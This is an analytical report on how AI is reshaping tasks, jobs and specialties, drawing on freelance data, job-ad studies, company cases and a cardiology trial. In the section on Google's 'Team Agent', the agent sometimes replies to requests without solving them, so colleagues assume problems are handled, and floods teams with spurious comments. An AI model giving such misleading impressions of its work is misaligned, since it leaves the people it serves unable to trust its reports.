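Records of ordinary work and hiring might show whether firms change who does what, which experiments can't show because they mostly leave jobs as they are. The records available by late 2026 show people using AI for tasks outside their own occupation, and clients asking freelancers for combinations of tasks that used to be rare. There is much less evidence that employers have changed how they divide tasks among regular jobs.

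### What clients ask one freelancer to do

New combinations of tasks should appear early on Upwork, an online marketplace where clients advertise projects to freelancers, because clients can ask for any mix of tasks without rewriting anyone's job. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, researchers at OpenAI and Upwork used a language model to identify AI-related projects, meaning those where the client wanted AI skills, required AI tools or needed someone to improve AI output. They sorted the work in each project into more than 400 standard tasks and compared AI-related projects with all the others.

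In data up to the end of 2025, AI-related projects were only slightly broader, with 3.35 tasks on average compared with 3.19. More of them had three or four tasks and fewer had one or two, but projects with five or more were no more common.

The combinations of tasks differed more. Uncommon pairs of tasks, meaning those that fewer than 200 ads had combined before generative AI, made up 8.4% of all pairs in the average AI-related project and 2.4% in the average other project. The difference held among projects with two or three tasks in the same category and month, where the pairs in AI-related projects had been about 40% rarer before generative AI.

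Much of this novelty comes from the AI tasks themselves. A client with an AI-related project nearly always wants something done with AI, and few clients used to combine that with, say, video editing. Between 72% and 85% of the uncommon pairs in AI-related projects included at least one AI task, depending on how the researchers defined the term. Among pairs in these projects with no AI task, 2.2% to 3.4% were uncommon, close to the 2.4% for other projects, although the researchers weighted the two averages differently. So there is little sign that clients have started to combine older specialties, such as bookkeeping and web design, and the researchers warn against reading the results as evidence that they have.

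AI-related projects were also bigger. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than those of other projects in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Clients therefore seem to be buying more work per contract rather than paying much more per hour.

Some work may have moved from freelancers to their clients. Researchers compared each category's share of Upwork ads with its share of ChatGPT conversations. In 43 of 63 categories, heavy ChatGPT use coincided with a falling share of Upwork ads, or light use with a rising share. Ads for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork ads overall between early 2023 and early 2025. For example, a shop owner who now writes product descriptions with ChatGPT has taken over a copywriter's task, but that change wouldn't appear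 in any job ad. However, the data don't link individual clients to ChatGPT accounts, and the other 20 categories didn't fit the pattern.

### Tasks from other people's occupations

According to an earlier OpenAI report cited in the freelance study, 43.5% of work-related ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific tasks involved an occupation other than the user's own.

The 43.5% figure doesn't measure how much time people spend on other people's work. It leaves out tasks that many occupations share, and people have most reason to ask about what they don't know. A lawyer may send ChatGPT ten questions about one spreadsheet and none about the contracts that fill the rest of the day. There is also no comparable figure from before ChatGPT, when the lawyer might have asked a colleague or used a search engine.

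*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) looks closely at one group of heavy users. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 staff and analysed their use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Many said they had become more "full-stack", meaning able to work on more parts of a product. Engineers who normally worked on servers and databases, for example, were building user interfaces. Some also worried about losing the deep skills they needed to check Claude's work, and said they now asked Claude questions they used to ask colleagues.

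The study found blurring between specialties within software engineering, which require fairly similar knowledge. Its evidence is self-reported by people who build and sell the tool. It is useful as an early case, but most companies have fewer programmers and less freedom to let them do each other's work.

The freelance study cites research by Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, who found that freelancers more exposed to AI moved away from their previous kind of work and bid on higher-value contracts, though specialised skills could limit how far they moved. A translator who becomes a video editor still has one specialty, so changing fields is different from blurring the boundaries between them.

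### Whether AI does neighbouring steps

If firms already use AI chains, in which a person checks only the last of several steps, the steps that AI does should be next to each other in the workflow. Demirer and colleagues tested this on two sets of workflows. One consists of the tasks in 872 occupations, in their most likely order as estimated by a language model. The other covers 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, in the order practitioners documented. They identified the steps AI already does using Anthropic's data on the tasks people bring to its chatbot, Claude.

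The average run of AI steps was 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were longer than those the researchers got by shuffling the same steps at random 1,000 times, but still short. If no run had more than two steps, an average of 1.45 would mean that 55% of runs were a single step.

Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI was 4 or 5 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the step immediately before or after. AI steps two places away made no clear difference.

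In their last test, Demirer and colleagues examined whether firms use AI less when the steps that suit it are scattered through a workflow. They found this effect in the business processes but no clear effect in the occupations. They suggest the results differ because the order of steps is known for the processes and only inferred for the occupations. That is plausible, but the process data also have a weakness. The researchers had to match each step to the most similar task in the occupational data, and after that only 4% of steps counted as done by AI.

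None of these tests directly measures chains, in which AI completes several tasks before a person checks the result. People who use Claude both to analyse data and to draft the report may check the analysis before the drafting starts. The data on Claude also date from 2025 or earlier, and chains are probably longer now that agents are more capable. Even long chains would show only how AI fits into existing jobs.

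### Work that waits for checking

If AI speeds up one stage of a process, unfinished work can pile up at the next. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied whether this happens in software. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At those rates, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before.

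Some of the extra code may be waiting for review or testing. Programmers with a fast assistant may also write more code that nobody needs, or put more into each release. Downloads did not rise as much as coding activity, so at least some of the extra work seems to have had little value to users.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. The backlog can grow even if testing speeds up, because a scientist who uses AI to think of twice as many hypotheses can test more than before and still fall behind.

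When verification is a bottleneck, organisations have a reason to employ more people to check work, or to have the people who produce it do more of the checking. Software testing's share of all ads on Upwork rose by 0.58 percentage points between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, to 8.7%, while web development's share fell by about 2 points. This fits with organisations hiring more people to check work, but mobile app development gained more than testing did, so AI may have little to do with the rise in testing or the fall in web development.

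### Fewer ads for planners and coordinators

Job ads cover far more of the economy than freelance projects do. *Skill Deprioritization*, a 2026 paper in the journal Management Science, uses them to study 1,820 listed American companies in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers counted ads that asked for skills in organising work. They then compared 966 companies in industries that were more exposed to language models with 854 in less exposed ones. Converted to percentages, their estimates of how far demand changed in the more exposed group, relative to the other, are:

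| Skill | Change in number of ads | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing work into tasks | −23% | Yes |
| Monitoring performance | −23% | Yes |
| Written communication | −21% | Yes |
| Coordination | −21% | Yes |
| Resolving conflicts | −20% | No |
| Solving operational problems | −19% | Yes |
| Live communication | −18% | Yes |
| Designing incentives | −14% | No |
| Matching people and tools to tasks | −9% | No |
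| Staffing | +18% | No |

The researchers conclude that companies first cut back on skills that AI can supply and continued to rely on people for work such as resolving conflicts. The table only weakly supports that distinction. The estimated fall for conflict resolution is almost as large as the one for coordination but less certain, perhaps because fewer ads mention conflict resolution.

The effect of AI is also hard to separate from a general fall in hiring at the same companies. When the researchers allowed for each company's total hiring, the falls in demand for coordination and task division remained. They also got similar results after leaving out technology and professional services companies. But demand for task division had already fallen by about 23% within three months of ChatGPT's release, which is too soon for companies to have reorganised much. The researchers therefore read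 their results as a sign of what companies expected from AI.

Those expectations fit Farach's model, in which AI lets each manager oversee more people. The more exposed companies advertised fewer management jobs relative to other jobs. That doesn't show whether the boundaries between functions blurred, because every function needs planning and coordination. A company could cut a project manager from each of its legal and marketing departments without changing the boundary between them.

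### Hiring for different jobs or rewriting the same ones

Job ads can change because employers hire for different jobs or because they rewrite the tasks within a job. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, separated these two causes in a sample of 9.4 million American ads from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each ad and classify them by whether generative AI could do them in much less time. They then calculated how exposed the average advertised job was to generative AI, and why that exposure changed.

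An invented example shows the method. Suppose half of a company's ads are for copywriters, whose work is 80% exposed to AI, and half for event managers, whose work is 30% exposed. Average exposure is 55%. The company then cuts copywriters to 40% of its ads and rewrites their job so that it is 70% exposed. Average exposure falls by 9 points, to 46%:

| Source of the change | Calculation | Points |
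|---|---|---|
| Hiring for different jobs | −0.1 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 | −5 |
| Rewriting the same jobs | 0.5 × (70 − 80) | −5 |
| Both at once | −0.1 × (70 − 80) | +1 |

In the American data, average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the decline from the third quarter of 2023 onwards to hiring for different jobs, 39.5% to rewriting and 8.5% to the two together. For senior jobs, hiring for different jobs accounted for about 71% of the decline. Both hiring for different jobs and rewriting changed junior jobs, which is relevant to the fall in junior hiring covered in a later section.

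This is the best evidence here that the content of regular jobs is changing, since it compares ads for the same occupation, industry and level of seniority. But exposure began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release late that year, so something other than generative AI must have contributed.

Lower exposure also doesn't show where the new tasks came from. A job ad for an accountant might drop data entry and add client advice, which accountants have always given, or it might add contract review, which lawyers used to do. Exposure could fall by the same amount in both cases, but only the second would blur the boundary between the accounting and legal functions. If the ad dropped data entry and added nothing, the job would have narrowed.

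### Broader jobs or fuller ads

*Toward Sustainable Workforce Development* (2026), by two economists in Guangzhou, analysed about 67 million Chinese job ads from 2019 to 2024 and sorted the skills in them into four groups: analytical, social, routine cognitive and routine manual. When a company's jobs became more exposed to AI, the skills it asked for were less important on average. If the exposure was in non-routine tasks, demand was also spread more evenly across the four groups. The paper calls this shift towards a shallower and more even mix of skills "de-coring", which does not mean that companies listed more skills.

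A "shallower" mix of skills is one that has moved towards skills with lower importance ratings in O*NET. The economists used these ratings because ads rarely state how well someone has to master a skill. The change is tiny, as a typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation) in routine tasks goes with a fall of about 0.006 in average importance, where routine cognitive skills average 3.1. The finding of a more even spread is less certain still, because the link with exposure in non-routine tasks disappears when the economists count positions instead of ads.

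Even a large change of this kind would not show that individual jobs had become broader, because the economists measured the mix of skills across a whole company. If a small firm advertised only for accountants one year, and for an accountant, a designer and a driver the next, its mix would become more even, although all three are specialists. The economists also measured exposure to AI by comparing job tasks with the text of AI patents, so they don't know which companies used AI.

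Other Chinese research suggests that AI may be changing job ads as well as jobs. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, studied 14 million ads by listed companies from 2018 to 2022. Companies with more AI patents listed more skills, both standard for the occupation and others. Some patent examiners approve more applications than others, so the number of AI patents a company has depends partly on luck. Chen and colleagues used this variation to test whether AI capability caused the longer lists, and concluded that it did.

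The same companies described a given job more consistently from ad to ad and used fewer vague phrases such as "familiar with". Chen and colleagues take this to mean that AI helps companies work out and state what a job already requires. An ad could then list six skills instead of four even if the job hasn't changed. But clearer descriptions don't explain everything, because the companies also asked for skills that were added to occupational standards between 2018 and 2022.

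Researchers at Peking University BiMBA, a business school, report that ads for jobs highly exposed to AI named more tasks and skills after ChatGPT's release. They also believe that AI is making those jobs more specialised and complex, which is hard to reconcile with de-coring. A study by Wiles and Horton, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that employers given AI-written drafts posted more jobs but described them less informatively. These findings make it risky to treat the number of skills in an ad as a measure of the job's breadth, particularly in ads written since ChatGPT's release.

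### Two studies that found no change

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. About 12% used generative AI for their job, ranging from under 3% to around a quarter by country. Interviewers also asked whether new technology had removed tasks from people's jobs or added new ones.

Henseke compared similar occupations in countries with different rates of AI use. Comparing AI users with non-users would be misleading, because people whose jobs are already changing may be quicker to try AI. Among people who worked with computers, Henseke found no clearly detectable effect of AI use on whether they reported losing or gaining tasks.

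The survey could easily have missed a small effect. Henseke cites Danish research in which about 8% of chatbot users said AI had given them entirely new tasks. If that rate held everywhere, AI would have given new tasks to 2% of workers in a country where a quarter used it, and to 0.2% where 3% did. With about 1,000 respondents per country, and many other technologies changing people's work, that gap of less than 2 percentage points would be hard to detect. Most interviews also took place in the first half of 2024, before agents were in wide use.

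*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, by Liu and Webber (2026) of the US Federal Reserve, covers the total number of job ads between September 2023 and November 2025. Industries that used AI more did not go on to post fewer ads, and neither did companies that had asked for AI skills. Taken at face value, the estimates for companies imply that AI adoption raised the number of ads in 2025 by around 0.1% at most, which Liu and Webber treat as no effect.

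Their measure of AI adoption counts companies that advertise for machine-learning experts, which are probably growing or building their own AI. It misses companies that give their accounts department a chatbot without advertising for such experts. The industry figures avoid this problem because they come from a business survey, but they are less precise.

### Why all of these results can be true

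Liu and Webber's result is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues, because the total number of ads can stay level while employers switch from one kind of job to another. Liu and Webber point out that other hiring must have offset any large fall in some occupations.

Timing explains some of the other differences. A job ad describes what an employer wants from its next hire, and a manager can rewrite it quickly. The people already doing that job keep their old duties until someone changes them. Suppose a company replaces 10% of its staff each year and advertises every new job as 20% broader. After two years, the average job is only 4% broader, even if the new staff do everything in the ad. A survey of all workers might miss a change that small, although every recent ad would show the broader jobs.

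Records of AI use cover people who chose to use AI, and in Anthropic's case people who work for an AI company. They may change their work years before most others do, or in ways that others never will. Europe's survey represents ordinary workers much better, but only about one in eight of them used generative AI at work in early 2024.

The records also differ in which of the three outcomes they could detect:

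| Record | Outcome it could detect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance ads | Blurring, if clients combine tasks from different specialties | Who did the work and what they had trained in |
| Messages to AI | Blurring, if people ask about other occupations' tasks | Time spent on those tasks, and all work without AI |
| Runs of AI steps | None directly | Who does the remaining steps |
| Output and backlogs | None directly | Who does the checking |
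| Tasks listed in job ads | Persistence or blurring | The jobs of existing staff |
| Skills across a whole company | None directly | Which person needs which skill |
| Workers' reports of task change | Persistence, if few tasks change anywhere | Which function a new task came from |
| Total number of ads | None | What the jobs contain |

Researchers could learn more about functions from the task lists that Wang and colleagues extracted from job ads than they can from the published findings. For example, they could calculate how much the tasks in ads for lawyers and for sales staff overlap each year. This would measure overlap in listed tasks rather than in working time, and it would have to adjust for the length of the ads. But a steady rise in overlap across many pairs of functions would be much better evidence that functions are blurring than a fall in exposure.

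New specialties would be harder to detect. Job ads can reveal a new title, and the growing demand for AI-generated video on Upwork might be the start of a specialty. But none of these studies include the data on working time and training that researchers would need to classify it as one.

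## Companies that have merged or redrawn roles

Several companies have described using AI to redraw their existing employees' jobs, but companies that succeed have more reason to talk about it. Suppose 100 companies merge roles and 20 benefit. If half of the successes and one in twenty of the failures become public, people will hear about ten successes and four failures, so the success rate will look like 71% when it is actually 20%.

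### WPP's 600 types of job

Until recently, the British advertising group WPP had about 55,000 job titles for roughly 100,000 employees. It used AI to map what people did each day, then replaced the titles with 600 "role archetypes" covering 85% of its staff, according to *AI is rewriting the rules of job titles* (Grainger, 2026). Each archetype covers about 140 people on average.

This may have changed people's titles much more than their work. For decades, WPP was a loose federation of agencies, each with its own identity (Birchall, 2026, *WPP’s sweeping restructure could save £500 million*). If a "senior designer" at one agency did the same work as a "design lead" at another, giving them the same title did not combine different jobs. To find out whether jobs blurred, someone would have to map people's tasks again and compare the two maps.

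Grainger's figures come from Josh Bersin, whose firm sells research and advice on human resources. The starting number is 60,000 in Bersin's interview with WPP's head of people strategy, *How WPP, The World’s Leading Ad Agency, Is Transforming Itself With AI*, but 65,000 in The Josh Bersin Company's *Reejig Launches Work Architecture Platform To Speed Transition to AI* (2025). The second article promotes the product of Reejig, the software vendor that helped WPP with the mapping. BriefGlance's *The End of the Job Description* repeats a claim that Reejig's work gave WPP "up to 25% capacity gains". Capacity usually means time that staff could put to other uses, rather than the amount of advertising produced, and "up to" suggests that much of the company gained less.

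In March 2023, before AI agents were in wide use, WPP's chief AI officer, Daniel Hulme, told the trade publication Mi3 that the company should assign people to work by their skills instead of their job titles. That could blur specialties if the same person worked as a designer on one project and an analyst on the next.

WPP's latest reorganisation partly goes the other way. Cindy Rose, who became chief executive in September 2025, is replacing the federation of agencies with one company of four units: creative, media, production and enterprise solutions. The first three are kinds of work, so the company is now divided more by function than by agency. WPP also split its top human resources job between one person responsible for the structure of the reorganisation and another responsible for performance and culture.

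WPP plans to let people try different disciplines, but a designer who moves into media buying has changed specialty rather than combined two. About 12,000 employees have spent an average of ten hours each on the company's AI courses, which may be enough to learn a tool but not another profession.

Job cuts make it harder to isolate the effect of AI. WPP's headcount fell from 108,044 in 2024 to 98,655 at the end of 2025, and dpa-AFX's *WPP Reportedly Plans Up To 1,000 More Job Cuts* (2026) covers a further round planned by the end of 2026. Marie-Claire Barker, one of WPP's two top human resources executives, told Birchall that the coming cuts would mainly affect human resources and finance, as the company streamlined its back offices and automated tasks with AI.

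AI is at most part of the reason WPP is combining its agencies. The company had lost major clients, including Coca-Cola's North American business, and issued a profit warning. It now aims to save £500 million a year. Combining the agencies would probably leave several teams doing the same payroll and accounting, and WPP could merge those teams without AI. In an interview for Cassidy's *AI won’t transform your business* (2026), Laura Weis, WPP's head of human-AI strategy, advised other companies to redesign roles rather than eliminate them.

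In October 2026 WPP said its turnaround was "on track", according to Reuters' *WPP says turnaround on track as third-quarter revenue decline narrows* (2026). Revenue was still falling, though more slowly, and the company pointed to renewed partnerships with Coca-Cola and DoorDash. None of this shows whether having fewer types of job helped.

The same doubt applies when a company removes a layer of managers and cites AI as the reason, since falling sales alone could explain the cut. The claim would be more convincing if the remaining managers each oversaw more people, used AI for the extra coordination, and continued to do so after sales recovered.

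### Fewer approvals at Publicis Sapient

Publicis Sapient, a consultancy, redesigned the work of its own marketers. Its leaders sorted marketing tasks into those AI could do alone, those where it could help a person, and those best left to people. The marketers designed the AI tools they wanted to use, and so took on a little of a technology department's work. They also wrote new job descriptions for themselves.

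*Redesigning work in the age of AI*, published by the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, reports that a marketing campaign that would once have needed 50 touchpoints or approvals needed only nine. The time to develop it fell from 20 days to as few as three.

Removing steps could account for nearly all of that saving. If all the steps took equally long, nine steps at the old pace of 0.4 days each would take 3.6 days, even if AI didn't speed up any of them. AI may have made the other 41 unnecessary, for example if a marketer no longer had to ask a designer for a first draft. But some may have been approvals that the company could have dropped years earlier, like the waiting that IBM Credit eliminated.

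Others may have been useful checks. To judge the new process, the company would need to compare errors in finished campaigns before and after the change, and report the average time as well as the best. Publicis Sapient sells this kind of redesign to clients, so it has a reason to present the change as a success.

### An agent that joined teams at Google

Companies can also introduce agents without redrawing jobs. Over five months, more than 20 teams at a large technology company worked with "Team Agent", which took part in their group chats and could edit their documents and report software bugs. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. All the researchers work at Google, and some built the agent, but none of the interviewers did.

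Team Agent's job was coordination. It arranged meetings, summarised discussions and kept track of projects, often without being asked. One participant called it a "lifesaver". In another team, it found a design document that an engineer had sent a month earlier but its approver had lost track of in the chat.

Team Agent also created extra work for people. It treated old drafts as current, and once left so many comments about supposed contradictions between documents that a team's developers lost part of a morning to them. It tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports meant for engineers. When someone asked for help in a group chat, the agent sometimes replied without solving the problem, and colleagues who saw the reply assumed the problem was being handled.

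Better models might avoid many of these mistakes, but the developers deliberately prevented Team Agent from using information from private conversations when it was in a group chat, to protect privacy. A participant pointed out that people tell a programme manager things in confidence, and the manager uses them to guide the group without repeating them. An agent can't take over that part of the manager's job unless colleagues trust its discretion. Some moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to chats that the agent couldn't see.

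In Imas and colleagues' model, human coordinators start to lose their jobs once AI coordinates well enough. Team Agent took over some coordination tasks in 2026, but people still had to supervise it, and it was often unclear who should. One participant compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people.

Qadri and colleagues did not test whether anyone's role changed. Eleven of the 17 people they interviewed were software engineers, and only three were programme managers, whose jobs overlapped most with the agent's. They also chose participants with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so the interviews can't show how many teams benefited. The interviews are still useful evidence of the problems that arise when a company gives an agent coordination work but leaves the team's jobs as they are.

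### How one person's job grew at RTL Nederland

At the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nederland, the division of labour in the creative department shifted because people started using an image generator. Jana Retkowsky, Ella Hafermalz and Marleen Huysman had access to the department for a year. VU Amsterdam's *What is the impact of generative AI on the creative sector?* (2026) describes how they observed and interviewed staff and analysed 207 AI-generated images, the instructions used to make them and the reactions to them.

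A creative director used to prepare rough concepts for a client to choose from. Graphic designers, photographers and others then developed the chosen concept together. The image generator Midjourney let the director produce a polished picture at the start. The researchers call this "process collapse", because one person could now think of an idea, test it and visualise it almost at once.

Clients tended to treat the polished picture as a promise of the final result, which made it harder to change. Designers and photographers joined later and had to work out how to produce what the AI had drawn. The director's job therefore became broader while theirs became narrower, although nobody's title changed. This is consistent with Gans's model, in which one job can widen at the expense of another.

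RTL's managers could easily misread the result. Someone still has to notice what is wrong with a picture and judge what is feasible to make, but an outsider may assume the software did everything. Hafermalz warns that companies could then make bad decisions about which people they need.

The study covers only one department, and Midjourney is not an agent that completes long tasks by itself. But the evidence is better in one respect than the evidence for WPP or Publicis Sapient, because the researchers watched the work being done and were not selling a redesign.

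### Disputes over who does the work and who repairs it

In *That's not your job* (The Irish Times, 2026), Sarah O'Connor reports Retkowsky's account of the tensions at the Dutch company. The creative directors enjoyed being able to visualise their own ideas and did not intend to take anyone's work, which made it harder for colleagues to object. Retkowsky thinks teams should have the awkward conversation anyway, because avoiding it can leave people sidelined.

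O'Connor argues that this kind of overlap usually spreads without any plan from management. In the OpenAI research on ChatGPT use covered earlier, about 17% of some 800,000 work-related messages concerned tasks from another occupation, 22% concerned specialised tasks from the user's own, and the rest concerned general tasks such as writing emails. The tasks from other occupations included fixing software, doing financial calculations and explaining regulations, according to Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026).

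Doing a colleague's task saves time only if the colleague doesn't have to put it right. Suppose a marketer spends an hour using AI to write a small program that would have taken a programmer two. The programmer then spends half an hour checking it, and one time in four has to spend two hours rewriting it. On average the company uses two hours, exactly as before:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 2

The marketer gets the program sooner and seems more productive, but the programmer has spent an hour on work that may not count towards any of their own targets.

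*Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2025) suggests how such conflicts arise. It draws on interviews in May and June 2025 with 22 people who design and build software products, including designers, engineers and product managers. All had used "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and having AI write it. Designers could now make working prototypes that used to require an engineer. But the code was unreliable, and new inequalities arose within teams over whom colleagues trusted and who was responsible for the result.

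Li and colleagues found that people's sense of ownership came from deciding what to make rather than from writing the code. A designer could therefore feel that a feature was theirs while an engineer had to fix its faults. Many participants used vibe coding mainly for personal projects and early prototypes, where this split matters less because the team can throw the code away. It is likely to cause more conflict when a designer's code goes into a product that engineers must maintain.

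O'Connor found the same overlap in a study of video game companies, where AI lets artists write code and programmers make art. Damian Grimshaw, one of the researchers, told her that these shifts between occupations matter as much as AI's effect on junior and senior staff, which gets more attention.

It is uncertain how common the problem is. Atlassian's *New research reveals how AI is making jobs bigger* reports a mid-2026 survey in which the heaviest AI users were nearly twice as likely to take on other teams' work. But 92% of all respondents said their duties had outgrown their job description in the past year, so AI is probably not the only cause. Keen employees may also be quicker to use AI and to volunteer for extra work. Atlassian sells software for managing teams, which may give it an interest in the findings.

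The extra work may also fall unevenly. After two workshops in July 2026, University of Notre Dame researchers concluded that the "invisible work" AI creates falls more heavily on middle managers and women, according to Husler's *'Invisible work' of AI falls disproportionately to middle managers, women*. Two workshops are enough to identify such a burden but not to measure its size.

A company could reduce these disputes by letting anyone produce a draft, giving the specialist the right to reject it, and counting time spent checking and repairing drafts as part of the specialist's job. How long the specialist remains necessary depends on whether other people can see their own mistakes. O'Connor recalls that typists disappeared because everyone else began to do their own typing. A manager who types a letter can usually spot a misspelt word, but a designer may not notice a security flaw in a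 program that appears to work, so programmers have a better chance than typists did of keeping part of the work.

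## Medical specialties as a test case

Medicine is a good place to test how much of a specialty rests on knowledge that AI can supply, because it has some of the firmest divisions of any profession and researchers have run randomised trials of AI in it. A paediatrician who wanted to read brain scans for a living would need years of training, then a hospital and insurers willing to accept them in the new role, whereas a designer who wants to write code needs little more than a colleague's agreement.

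### How medicine divided

The historian George Weisz, in *Divide and Conquer* (2006), traces modern specialties to Paris in the 1830s and 1840s. Doctors there wanted to do research, which required seeing many patients with the same disease, and the city's large hospitals had enough of them. Administrators were also sorting patients into separate institutions, such as those for children or skin diseases. Adam Smith's point that the size of the market limits specialisation also applied, since a village could not have kept an eye doctor busy.

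New instruments gave doctors another reason to specialise. The ophthalmoscope, invented around 1850, let them see the back of a living eye, but interpreting what they saw took practice. Paris already had specialists by then, so instruments probably strengthened the divisions rather than starting them. As knowledge grew, doctors also had more to learn before they could be useful, the same burden Jones described for inventors.

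For a long time any doctor could claim to be a specialist. American eye doctors set up the first certifying board in 1916, and other fields followed. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS) dates from 1933 and now has 24 member boards, which certify doctors in 38 specialties and 89 subspecialties. There were 1,020,705 doctors with an active certificate on 30 June 2026. According to ABMS, the boards issued 36,206 new specialty certificates and 15,018 new subspecialty certificates in 2025.

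### What keeps the specialties apart

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for jurisdiction over work and press their claims in law, public opinion and the workplace. The boundaries between professions are usually loosest in the workplace. In a busy hospital, for example, an experienced nurse takes on work that formally belongs to doctors, and nobody objects as long as it goes well.

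American law restricts who may practise medicine but hardly restricts which specialty a doctor practises. A state medical licence covers all of medicine, so a dermatologist may legally treat heart failure. Training, hospital rules and liability prevent this. A cardiologist typically spends three years training in internal medicine and three more in cardiology. Hospitals decide which procedures each doctor may perform, and often ask for board certification. A generalist who treats a patient most colleagues would have referred to a specialist risks a negligence claim if the treatment goes wrong.

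Payment also favours specialists. Where insurers pay by procedure, a doctor who performs the same procedure all day usually earns more than a doctor who spends the day diagnosing patients. Under referral rules, patients reach specialists through a generalist, so both doctors have a recognised role in their care.

Existing law allows a general cardiologist to use an AI system for help with a rare disease, though the hospital, the insurer and the courts may all affect whether the cardiologist does so. The law would have to change before an AI system could prescribe drugs by itself.

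### Why radiologists still read scans

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to read images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training people, because the advice also depended on much that was outside Hinton's expertise.

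Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and they are in short supply. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that their average salary was $571,000 in 2025. ABMS (2025) counts 68,325 doctors certified by the radiology board.

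The number of radiologists is weak evidence about demand for them, because the number of training places limits how many can qualify. If AI had halved the need for radiologists, hospitals might have had fewer vacancies but just as many radiologists. High pay alongside a shortage is better evidence that demand has held up, though it can't show how high pay would have been without AI.

By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, roughly three quarters of them for radiology. But most of these products look for one thing, such as a bleed in the brain or a broken wrist, while a radiologist has to notice anything that matters. Suppose a scan takes ten minutes to read, including one minute to look for bleeds. A tool that finds bleeds perfectly would save the radiologist one minute, but they would still have to examine the whole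 scan for other problems.

Someone still has to check an AI tool's work, even when the tool reads the whole image. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that AI makes some mistakes a person wouldn't, so radiologists have to evaluate each of its decisions. Another radiologist, Andrew Moriarity, told Issue Number One (2026) that medical AI reminded him of early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car.

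In a study published in 2013, researchers observed radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals and found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. The radiologists also decided which scans patients needed, discussed results with other doctors, supervised trainees and carried out procedures such as biopsies. If software halved the time they spent interpreting images, it would save about 18% of their working day, minus any time spent checking the software's output.

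A radiologist's tasks are hard to separate, partly because they inform one another and partly because someone has to sign the report. Insurers pay for a doctor's interpretation, and a court can hold that doctor responsible. These rules could change without any improvement in AI. In Europe, ChestLink has had approval since 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals can separate image reading from the rest of the job if they trust the results and regulators allow it, but so far only for easy cases.

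If AI makes scans cheaper to read, doctors may also order enough extra scans to keep radiologists as busy as before, as in the earlier example of cheaper contracts. Inside Story's precedent for AI is hospitals' switch from film to digital systems in the early 2000s, which made radiologists more productive.

### General cardiologists with a specialist's AI

AI might let generalists keep cases that now go to specialists, depending on how it affects the generalists' judgement. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu et al., 2026) tested this effect at Stanford with AMIE, an experimental medical AI from Google. The cases were patients with suspected inherited diseases of the heart muscle, which can kill young adults without warning. An implanted defibrillator can prevent many of these deaths, but 27 American states have no specialist centre for the most common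 of these diseases.

Nine general cardiologists assessed 107 past patients from their records. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one randomly assigned to use AMIE and the other to work without it. Both filled in the same form, which covered whether the patient needed a specialist centre, the likely diagnosis, further tests and treatment. The cardiologist with AMIE could read AMIE's completed form and ask it questions. Subspecialists in inherited heart disease then compared each pair of assessments without knowing which had involved AI.

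| Subspecialists' judgement | Without AMIE | With AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Better assessment overall (20.6% were ties) | 32.7% | 46.7% |
| Contained a clinically significant error | 24.3% | 13.1% |
| Left out something important | 37.4% | 17.8% |

AMIE reduced the number of patients whose assessments had significant errors from 26 to 14, and the number whose assessments had important omissions from 40 to 19. The cardiologists thought it saved them time in about half the cases. In seven of the 107 cases, they reported hallucinations (statements with no basis in the records) that were likely to matter clinically. AMIE once described an abnormality of the heart wall that was not in the imaging report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it.

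O'Sullivan and colleagues found that AMIE most clearly improved general cardiologists' treatment plans and choice of tests for these patients. They found no clear difference in diagnosis or in decisions about whether to refer patients to a specialist centre.

This is good evidence that AI can supply some specialist knowledge to a doctor from a neighbouring field. It agrees with the IG Group experiment, where AI helped people most when the task was close to what they already knew. But the trial did not include subspecialists doing the same task for comparison. General cardiologists with AMIE did better than those without it, but they might still have done much worse than the subspecialists who now receive the referrals.

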